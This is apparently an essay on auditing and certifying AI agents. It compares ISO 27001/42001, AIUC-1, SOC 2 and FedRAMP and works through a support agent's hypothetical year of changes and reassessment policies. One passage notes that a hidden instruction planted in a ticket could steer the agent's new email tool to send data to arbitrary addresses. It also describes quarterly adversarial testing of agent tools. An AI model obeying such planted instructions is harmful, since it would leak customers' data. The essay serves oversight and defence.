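Certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, follow the same three-year cycle as those for ISO/IEC 42001. The yearly surveillance audit covers only part of the management system, and the certification body repeats the full audit before renewing the certificate. At each visit the auditor must review changes, complaints and the company's internal audits.

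ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds requirements for bodies that certify companies against 42001. Under the general rules, a company that wants to widen its scope applies to the certification body, which decides how much extra auditing is needed and can do it during a surveillance visit. Companies must also report major changes without waiting for the visit. For example, AACI, which certifies healthcare organisations, requires clients to report changes that affect their scope and can then extend or reduce that scope (*Changes that affect the certificate*).

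This procedure works well when a company opens an office or starts a new line of business. It will often miss a new connector, because a management-system certificate usually defines its scope by activities and locations. If the scope is "development and operation of customer-support software", the support agent can gain access to a billing system, a contracts folder and a year of call recordings and still be within scope. The company then has no reason to apply for an extension, and the auditor may not examine any of these sources at the next visit.

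### Quarterly tests under AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures AI agents, publishes AIUC-1, a standard specifically for agents. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported on 19 October that the AICPA had partnered with AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The two complement each other because a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a company's controls over a whole period, and AIUC-1 adds repeated tests of how the agent behaves.

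AIUC-1 requires independent tests more often than FedRAMP or ISO does. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, a certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) gives the same timetable, with quarterly attacks by testers and a yearly review of controls. Under a requirement especially relevant to growing agents, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, outside experts must test every three months whether the agent's tools can be made to perform unauthorized actions, open restricted information or make decisions beyond their intended scope. Their report must track both faults and repairs.

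These tests examine the agent as it is that quarter, which should help with new abilities. Sigman (2026) writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that AIUC evaluates systems in production, so a new connector could affect the results even if nobody had listed it. But a tester who doesn't know about the connector may never try to misuse it.

The published accounts describe a timetable for testing, and neither Fin nor the Cloud Security Alliance mentions an event that would bring the next test forward. AIUC is aware of the problem, since its submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists unexpected changes by providers among the risks of AI. A customer who wants an earlier test after such a change should ask for one in the contract.

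Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor also chooses which agent, tools and data flows the certificate covers. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools and model versions the auditors covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. Fin adds that AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so buyers should also check which version of the standard the auditors used.

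AIUC's independence is also open to question, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Sigman, whose firm Schellman audits against the standard, says that AIUC's staff also help companies fix gaps before testing them. Separate firms such as Schellman and BSI provide some protection by auditing each company's controls, but AIUC accredits these auditors and the company chooses among them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified unsafe agents. That is a real incentive, but it is weaker for harms that the policies exclude or that take years to appear.

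| Arrangement | Provider's own work between assessments | Independent checks | What brings an earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, Classes B to D | Automated validation and a report every 3 months | Yearly | A change of certification class |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Internal audits and management reviews | Yearly visit; full audit every 3 years | A major change, or a request to widen the scope |
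| AIUC-1 | The vendor's own monitoring | Tests every 3 months; yearly audit of controls | None that Fin or the Cloud Security Alliance mentions |

### What an independent party adds to automated evidence

A dashboard that has shown no unlisted connectors for 300 days is useful evidence, but it comes from the company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes between an outside assessor confirming that a developer ran its tests properly and applying independent methods. An assessor can do either with a baseline comparison. To confirm the company's comparison, the assessor can choose a past date, obtain the access records directly from the connected systems, rebuild the list of connections and check whether the company's version matches.

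An independent tester could add ten harmless connectors at unannounced times and count the alerts. If the company's software finds all ten, that is fairly good evidence that it reliably detects new connectors, because software that caught only 80% of them would find all ten about 11% of the time. The same method works for scanners, with invented bank details in place of connectors.

Research on auditing agents continuously has produced more proposals than results. *AI Governance Verified* (2026) proposes a monthly, cryptographically secured statement about a company's AI agents, covering eight areas of control, but has no results from using it. Levy and Berger also argue for continuous assurance but don't measure how much growth it catches. Existing measurements cover only parts of continuous auditing, and in both *SchemaCaps* and *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, partial checks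 missed changes.

Cryptography can prove that nobody has altered a record since the company made it, but not that the record was complete. If the monitoring software never checked a sales team's connector, a signed report that omits the connector is still authentic. So the assessor should start from the systems that hold the data, and also check for days when the monitoring wasn't running.

FedRAMP advises its assessors to use automated evidence where it answers the question, including complete sets of results instead of samples. It also advises them to ask the provider's engineers about design choices and how the system can fail, then test their answers. UKAS, the body that accredits British certifiers, asks them in its bulletin *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) to document where they use AI in their own work, how far they rely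 on it and whether they try to delegate any decisions to it.

Some decisions are hard to delegate to a program because they depend on what the company should allow. A program can report that the support agent's account has been able to open the payroll folder for 90 days and that the folder is on the company's approved list, but an assessor would ask why a support agent needs to open it.

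## One agent's year of changes judged under each regime

The three approaches are easiest to compare on the same set of changes. Suppose the company behind the support agent sells it to businesses and federal agencies. An assessor examined everything the agent could reach on 1 January 2027. Seven changes follow that year:

- On 1 March the company moves to a newer model from the same supplier, which can read images as well as text.
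- On 5 April it gives the agent read-only access to a folder of product manuals on a shared drive.
- On 3 May an office manager, who is allowed to edit that folder, saves 12 staff appraisals there by mistake.
- On 1 June the agent starts keeping notes about each customer between conversations.
- On 2 August the supplier retrains the company's copy of the model on transcripts of past conversations, including agencies' conversations.
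- On 1 September the agent gains a tool that can send email to any address.
- On 1 November one agency picks a connector from the company's menu and links the agent to its own archive of permit applications.

The company has a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the calendar year and a FedRAMP 20x certification. It has also privately agreed with its assessor on a permitted range, modelled on a predetermined change control plan. FDA's guidance on such plans covers only AI-enabled medical devices, so it does not apply to a support agent.

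The assessor has approved three kinds of change in advance, each with its own tests: read-only folders of product documents, newer models from the same supplier that accept only text, and retraining on transcripts after the company has removed identifying details. The approval for folders continues after a model change if the folders pass their tests again with the new model. In the earlier draft, it expired whenever the model changed.

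### The verdicts side by side

An asterisk marks a verdict that rests on judgement.

| Change | SOC 2 Type 2 report | FedRAMP | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | Disclose* | Transformative* | Outside: the assessor must examine it first |
| Shared-drive folder | Disclose* | Adaptive* | Inside: the company runs the agreed tests |
| Staff appraisals | Nothing required* | Nothing required* | A scan must block them |
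| Memory | Disclose* | Transformative* | Outside |
| Retraining | Disclose* | Transformative | Inside* |
| Email tool | Disclose | Transformative* | Outside, and the folder tests must be repeated |
| One agency's connector | Nothing required | Nothing required* | Outside* |

The next table shows when customers would first learn of each change, followed by who independent would test it.

| Change | SOC 2 Type 2 report | FedRAMP | Permitted range |
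|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | March 2028; the auditor, if sampled | Six weeks before; the assessor, at the yearly visit | Before release; the assessor, before release |
| Shared-drive folder | March 2028; the auditor, if sampled | Up to two weeks after; the assessor, at the yearly visit | On release; nobody until the next audit |
| Staff appraisals | Probably never; nobody, except by luck | Probably never; nobody, except by luck | Probably never; nobody |
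| Memory | March 2028; the auditor, if sampled | Six weeks before; the assessor, at the yearly visit | Before release; the assessor, before release |
| Retraining | March 2028; the auditor, if sampled | Six weeks before; the assessor, at the yearly visit | On release; nobody until the next audit |
| Email tool | March 2028; the auditor, if sampled | Six weeks before; the assessor, at the yearly visit | Before release; the assessor, before release |
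| One agency's connector | Not from the report; nobody | Only that agency knows; nobody | Only that agency knows; nobody, unless it hires someone |

The SOC 2 date, 14 March 2028, assumes that the report takes as long as ANS's did. Customers would then read about the new model 379 days after the company adopted it. The auditor would have tested the controls over the change, such as who approved it, but might never have given the agent a picture to process.

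FedRAMP's definitions recommend that providers also notify potential agency customers in most cases, but the provider can decide not to. An agency still choosing a product may therefore know less than one that has already bought it.

The dates for the permitted range depend on the company's contracts. FDA recommends that a device's public summary list the planned changes and their tests, and that the maker update the labelling with each change to show the device's current performance and the data used. A support company could do the same by publishing its permitted range and release notes. Customers would then learn in January that the company might retrain the model, and in August that it had done so.

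In one respect, the range is stricter than the FDA plan it is modeled on, because the support company's assessor would check the test records at the next audit. When a device maker next applies for authorization, FDA wants a summary of the changes made under the plan but does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

The SOC 2 verdicts use the current criteria, which will probably still apply to a report for 2027. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, counts three change management criteria in the AICPA's draft, compared with one today. The draft would also have auditors consider how a company evaluates third-party AI models, programming interfaces and plugins. Fitzgerald works for Secureframe, which sells compliance software, but writes fairly cautiously and notes that guidance on applying the criteria to AI is still in development. The draft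 would give an auditor more reason to look at the new model and the email tool, but Fitzgerald mentions nothing in it that would apply to new files in an old folder.

### Opposing readings of the planned changes

Management could argue that the company's SOC 2 description is still true with the newer model, and under FedRAMP the company could call the switch an adaptive change. Either way, it would be overlooking the passport scans in old tickets. The company could avoid the dispute by using software to remove images before they reach the model. The new model would then handle only text and could qualify for the permitted range.

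The shared-drive folder is harder to classify. A read-only folder of published manuals may be too minor to disclose in a SOC 2 report, though it adds a source that customers can't otherwise know about. Under FedRAMP it looks adaptive, because no agency stores data in it. But if an outside firm hosts the drive, the agent's searches may send that firm words from an agency's tickets, such as "refund for disability permit". That would resemble integrating a new third-party service, which FedRAMP gives as an example of a transformative change. The company can settle the question by checking what the agent's searches contain.

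If the folder counts as an adaptive change, agencies now get no advance notice of it. Previously, providers had to give 30 days' notice of any significant change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Adding memory is better read as a transformative change under FedRAMP. One test for a transformative change is whether customers have to do something new or significantly different to meet their own responsibilities, and an agency would have to decide how long the agent may keep notes about members of the public and who may read them. The case for treating memory as minor is that the notes repeat what customers have already written in tickets. Management might therefore leave it out of the SOC 2 disclosure. The company could also call it adaptive under FedRAMP, whose examples include larger-than-normal feature improvements that took several weeks to develop but aren't a major new service.

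With the email tool, a hidden instruction in a ticket can choose who receives a message, whereas a ticket reply goes only to the person who wrote the ticket. This difference weakens an argument the company could make, that email adds little and is adaptive because the agent already sends messages to strangers through the ticket system. The tool also affects changes that the assessor approved earlier, because text from the manuals folder can now leave by a new route. The folder tests have to be repeated because FDA tells device makers to check whether a change outside the plan affects the risk controls inside it.

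### Retraining on transcripts

The regimes differ most on retraining. It is one of the main changes FDA designed its plans for, but FedRAMP lists training on federal customer data as an example of a transformative change. FDA is mainly concerned with whether the retrained device still works for patients, while FedRAMP is concerned with what happens to agencies' data. A retrained support agent could answer questions better and still repeat one customer's complaint to another.

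A range that covers retraining therefore needs a test for leaks as well as one for quality. For example, the company could plant 100 invented customer records among the transcripts, retrain the model, and then try to make it reproduce them. The model would pass only if it reproduced none of the records.

The quality test needs to change too. Under the draft range, the agent answers 500 past questions, and some of those conversations may be in the transcripts. The company should set those conversations aside before it retrains, as device makers do with their test data.

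The opposing view is that no assessor should approve retraining in advance, because software that removes names will miss some details, each set of transcripts is different, and nobody can reliably make a model forget one customer. These objections are strong for conversations about health or debt but weaker for questions about deliveries, where advance approval seems reasonable if the leak test is demanding.

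In the SOC 2 report, management might treat retraining as routine development if the company had made no promise about using transcripts. Customers who care should ask for such a promise, which would make the retraining much harder to leave out of the report. Under FedRAMP, the company could leave agencies' transcripts out of the training data. FedRAMP's example would then not apply directly, and the change could count as adaptive.

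### The connector that one agency adds

When the agency links its permit archive, management has nothing to disclose in the SOC 2 report, as with the hotel chain's connectors. The outcome under FedRAMP is less certain. The change could be treated as the agency's, since the agency made it. But the company runs the connector, which now carries federal customer data, so the company might have to document the new flow and classify the change. A sensible compromise would be to classify each connector when the company adds it to the menu, before any agency can switch it on.

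That would cover the connector software but not what the agent can do with permit applications. FedRAMP lets a provider's certification package include material about things outside the certified service, if the provider clearly marks and separates that material. The company could use this supplement to tell agencies which combinations of connectors to avoid.

The permitted range excludes the connector because the assessor agreed that range with the company, which doesn't control the archive. The argument for including it relies on FDA's provision for local changes at particular hospitals. The company could similarly offer agencies a range of their own, with tests that each agency runs before switching on a connector. This would help careful agencies, but nobody independent would test the result.

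### The staff appraisals

The appraisals are the most private material the agent gains all year, but neither SOC 2 nor FedRAMP clearly requires the company to do anything about them. One reason, again, is that nobody changed the software, so nobody filed a ticket. The other is that the appraisals belong to the company's own staff, while both regimes mainly protect customers.

FedRAMP's data-handling test covers data that agencies supply, and agencies did not supply the appraisals. SOC 2 requires management to disclose only changes relevant to its "service commitments and system requirements", according to BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide*. The company made those commitments to customers and probably promised them nothing about staff records. If an agency's staff had saved personnel files in a folder that the agent reads, those files would be federal customer data and immediately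 in scope.

The rules can also reasonably be read the other way. FedRAMP's definition of a significant change includes effects on privacy, without specifying whose. It also lists as transformative any increase in the security category of a service that actively handles federal customer data. The agent is such a service, and access to appraisals might raise its category. In SOC 2, management could count compliance with privacy law among its "system requirements" and disclose the mistake on that basis. I don't expect many companies to adopt either reading voluntarily.

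Customers might not hear about even a leak. Suppose that in July the agent quotes an employee's appraisal in a reply to a shopper. The SOC 2 criteria require management to disclose the nature, timing, extent and outcome of significant incidents, but Plante Moran explains that this covers only incidents with a material impact. Those are most likely incidents that required public disclosure or a regulatory filing, led to sanctions, or seriously affected the company's operations or reputation. One leaked appraisal may not qualify. It may not qualify under FedRAMP either, which requires reports of incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If neither rule applies, the employee would have to rely on privacy law and on the employer.

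The permitted range does better because its content test looks for personal data about anyone, but it is still imperfect. If the scanner recognises 95% of such files and its mistakes are independent, there is a 46% chance that it lets through at least one of the 12 (1 − 0.95¹²). The company can reduce this risk by blocking the whole batch when any file fails, because the scanner would then have to miss all 12 for any to get through. But its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Appraisals are mostly prose, and a scanner that misses one may miss the others for the same reason.

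### Three reassessment policies compared

The company could have an assessor examine the agent once a year, after every change, or only after changes outside the permitted range. We can compare these policies by counting one unassessed day for each day a change is live before anyone independent has examined it. If two changes are live and unexamined on the same day, that day counts twice.

The comparison leaves out the agency's connector, because the company's assessor would need the agency's permission to test it. It also assumes that:

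- the yearly assessment takes place on 1 January 2028 and finds everything
- the company releases each change on the date given, and an assessor called in early finishes 14 days later
- under reassessment at every change, the assessor examines the whole agent each time, including the files it can read
- under the permitted range, an assessor called in early examines only the new change, while the company scans new files

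| Policy | Assessments, including the yearly one | Unassessed days | Of these, days under tests approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | 1 | 1,308 | 0 |
| Reassessment at every change | 6 | 113 | 0 |
| Permitted range with triggers, if the scan stops the appraisals | 4 | 465 | 423 |
| Permitted range with triggers, if the scan misses them | 4 | 708 | 423 |

Reassessment at every change leaves the fewest unassessed days. The five known changes each wait 14 days for assessment, for a total of 70 days. Nobody calls the assessor about the appraisals, but the assessor finds them on 15 June, during the visit prompted by the memory feature, after they have gone unassessed for 43 days.

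Reassessing at every change also takes the most time. If a full assessment takes 10 working days and a short visit takes 2, the assessor spends 10 days under yearly review, 60 under reassessment at every change and 16 under the permitted range.

How the permitted range compares with the other regimes depends on how much customers trust the company's own tests. If the scan works, only 42 days pass with neither an independent examination nor a test approved in advance. The other 423 days without an independent examination come from the manuals folder and the retrained model, which only the company has tested. A customer who gives those tests no weight would prefer reassessment at every change.

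The company can narrow this gap without any more visits by asking the assessor, at each return, to also examine everything it has added under the range. The assessor would then examine the manuals folder by 15 June and the retrained model by 15 September. Unassessed days would fall from 465 to 157, though the visits would be somewhat longer. If the scan had missed the appraisals, the assessor could also find them in June, and the total would be 200 days.

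Some of the advantage over yearly review comes from the scanner alone. A company that kept the yearly review but successfully scanned the folder would have 1,065 unassessed days instead of 1,308.

The 14-day assumption is also more lenient than the device rules, which generally require a maker to wait for authorization before releasing a significant change outside its plan. If the support company waited too, the planned changes would cause 70 days of delay under reassessment at every change, or 42 under the permitted range, instead of unassessed days.

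These totals depend on the mix of changes. Two of the company's five planned changes fell inside the agreed range. If none had, the assessor would have made as many visits as under reassessment at every change, and the work of agreeing on the range would have been wasted.

### A model scope statement

The company could have published the statement below in January. The assessor's conclusion covers only the statement's first sentence. The rest is the company's own commitment, which customers could write into their contracts. The statement defines protected data broadly enough to include the appraisals.

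> On 1 January 2027, an independent assessor examined our support agent, which used model version 4 to read tickets, customer records and help articles and to reply through the ticket system. We may add read-only folders of product documents, adopt newer text-only models from the same supplier, and retrain on transcripts without identifying details, if each change passes the agreed tests. The assessor must examine any other new data source, memory, ability or way of sending information before we release it. The assessor has not tested the connectors that customers add and control. This statement lapses on 1 January 2028, or as soon as we exceed these limits or the agent can read a new kind of personal data about anyone, including our staff.
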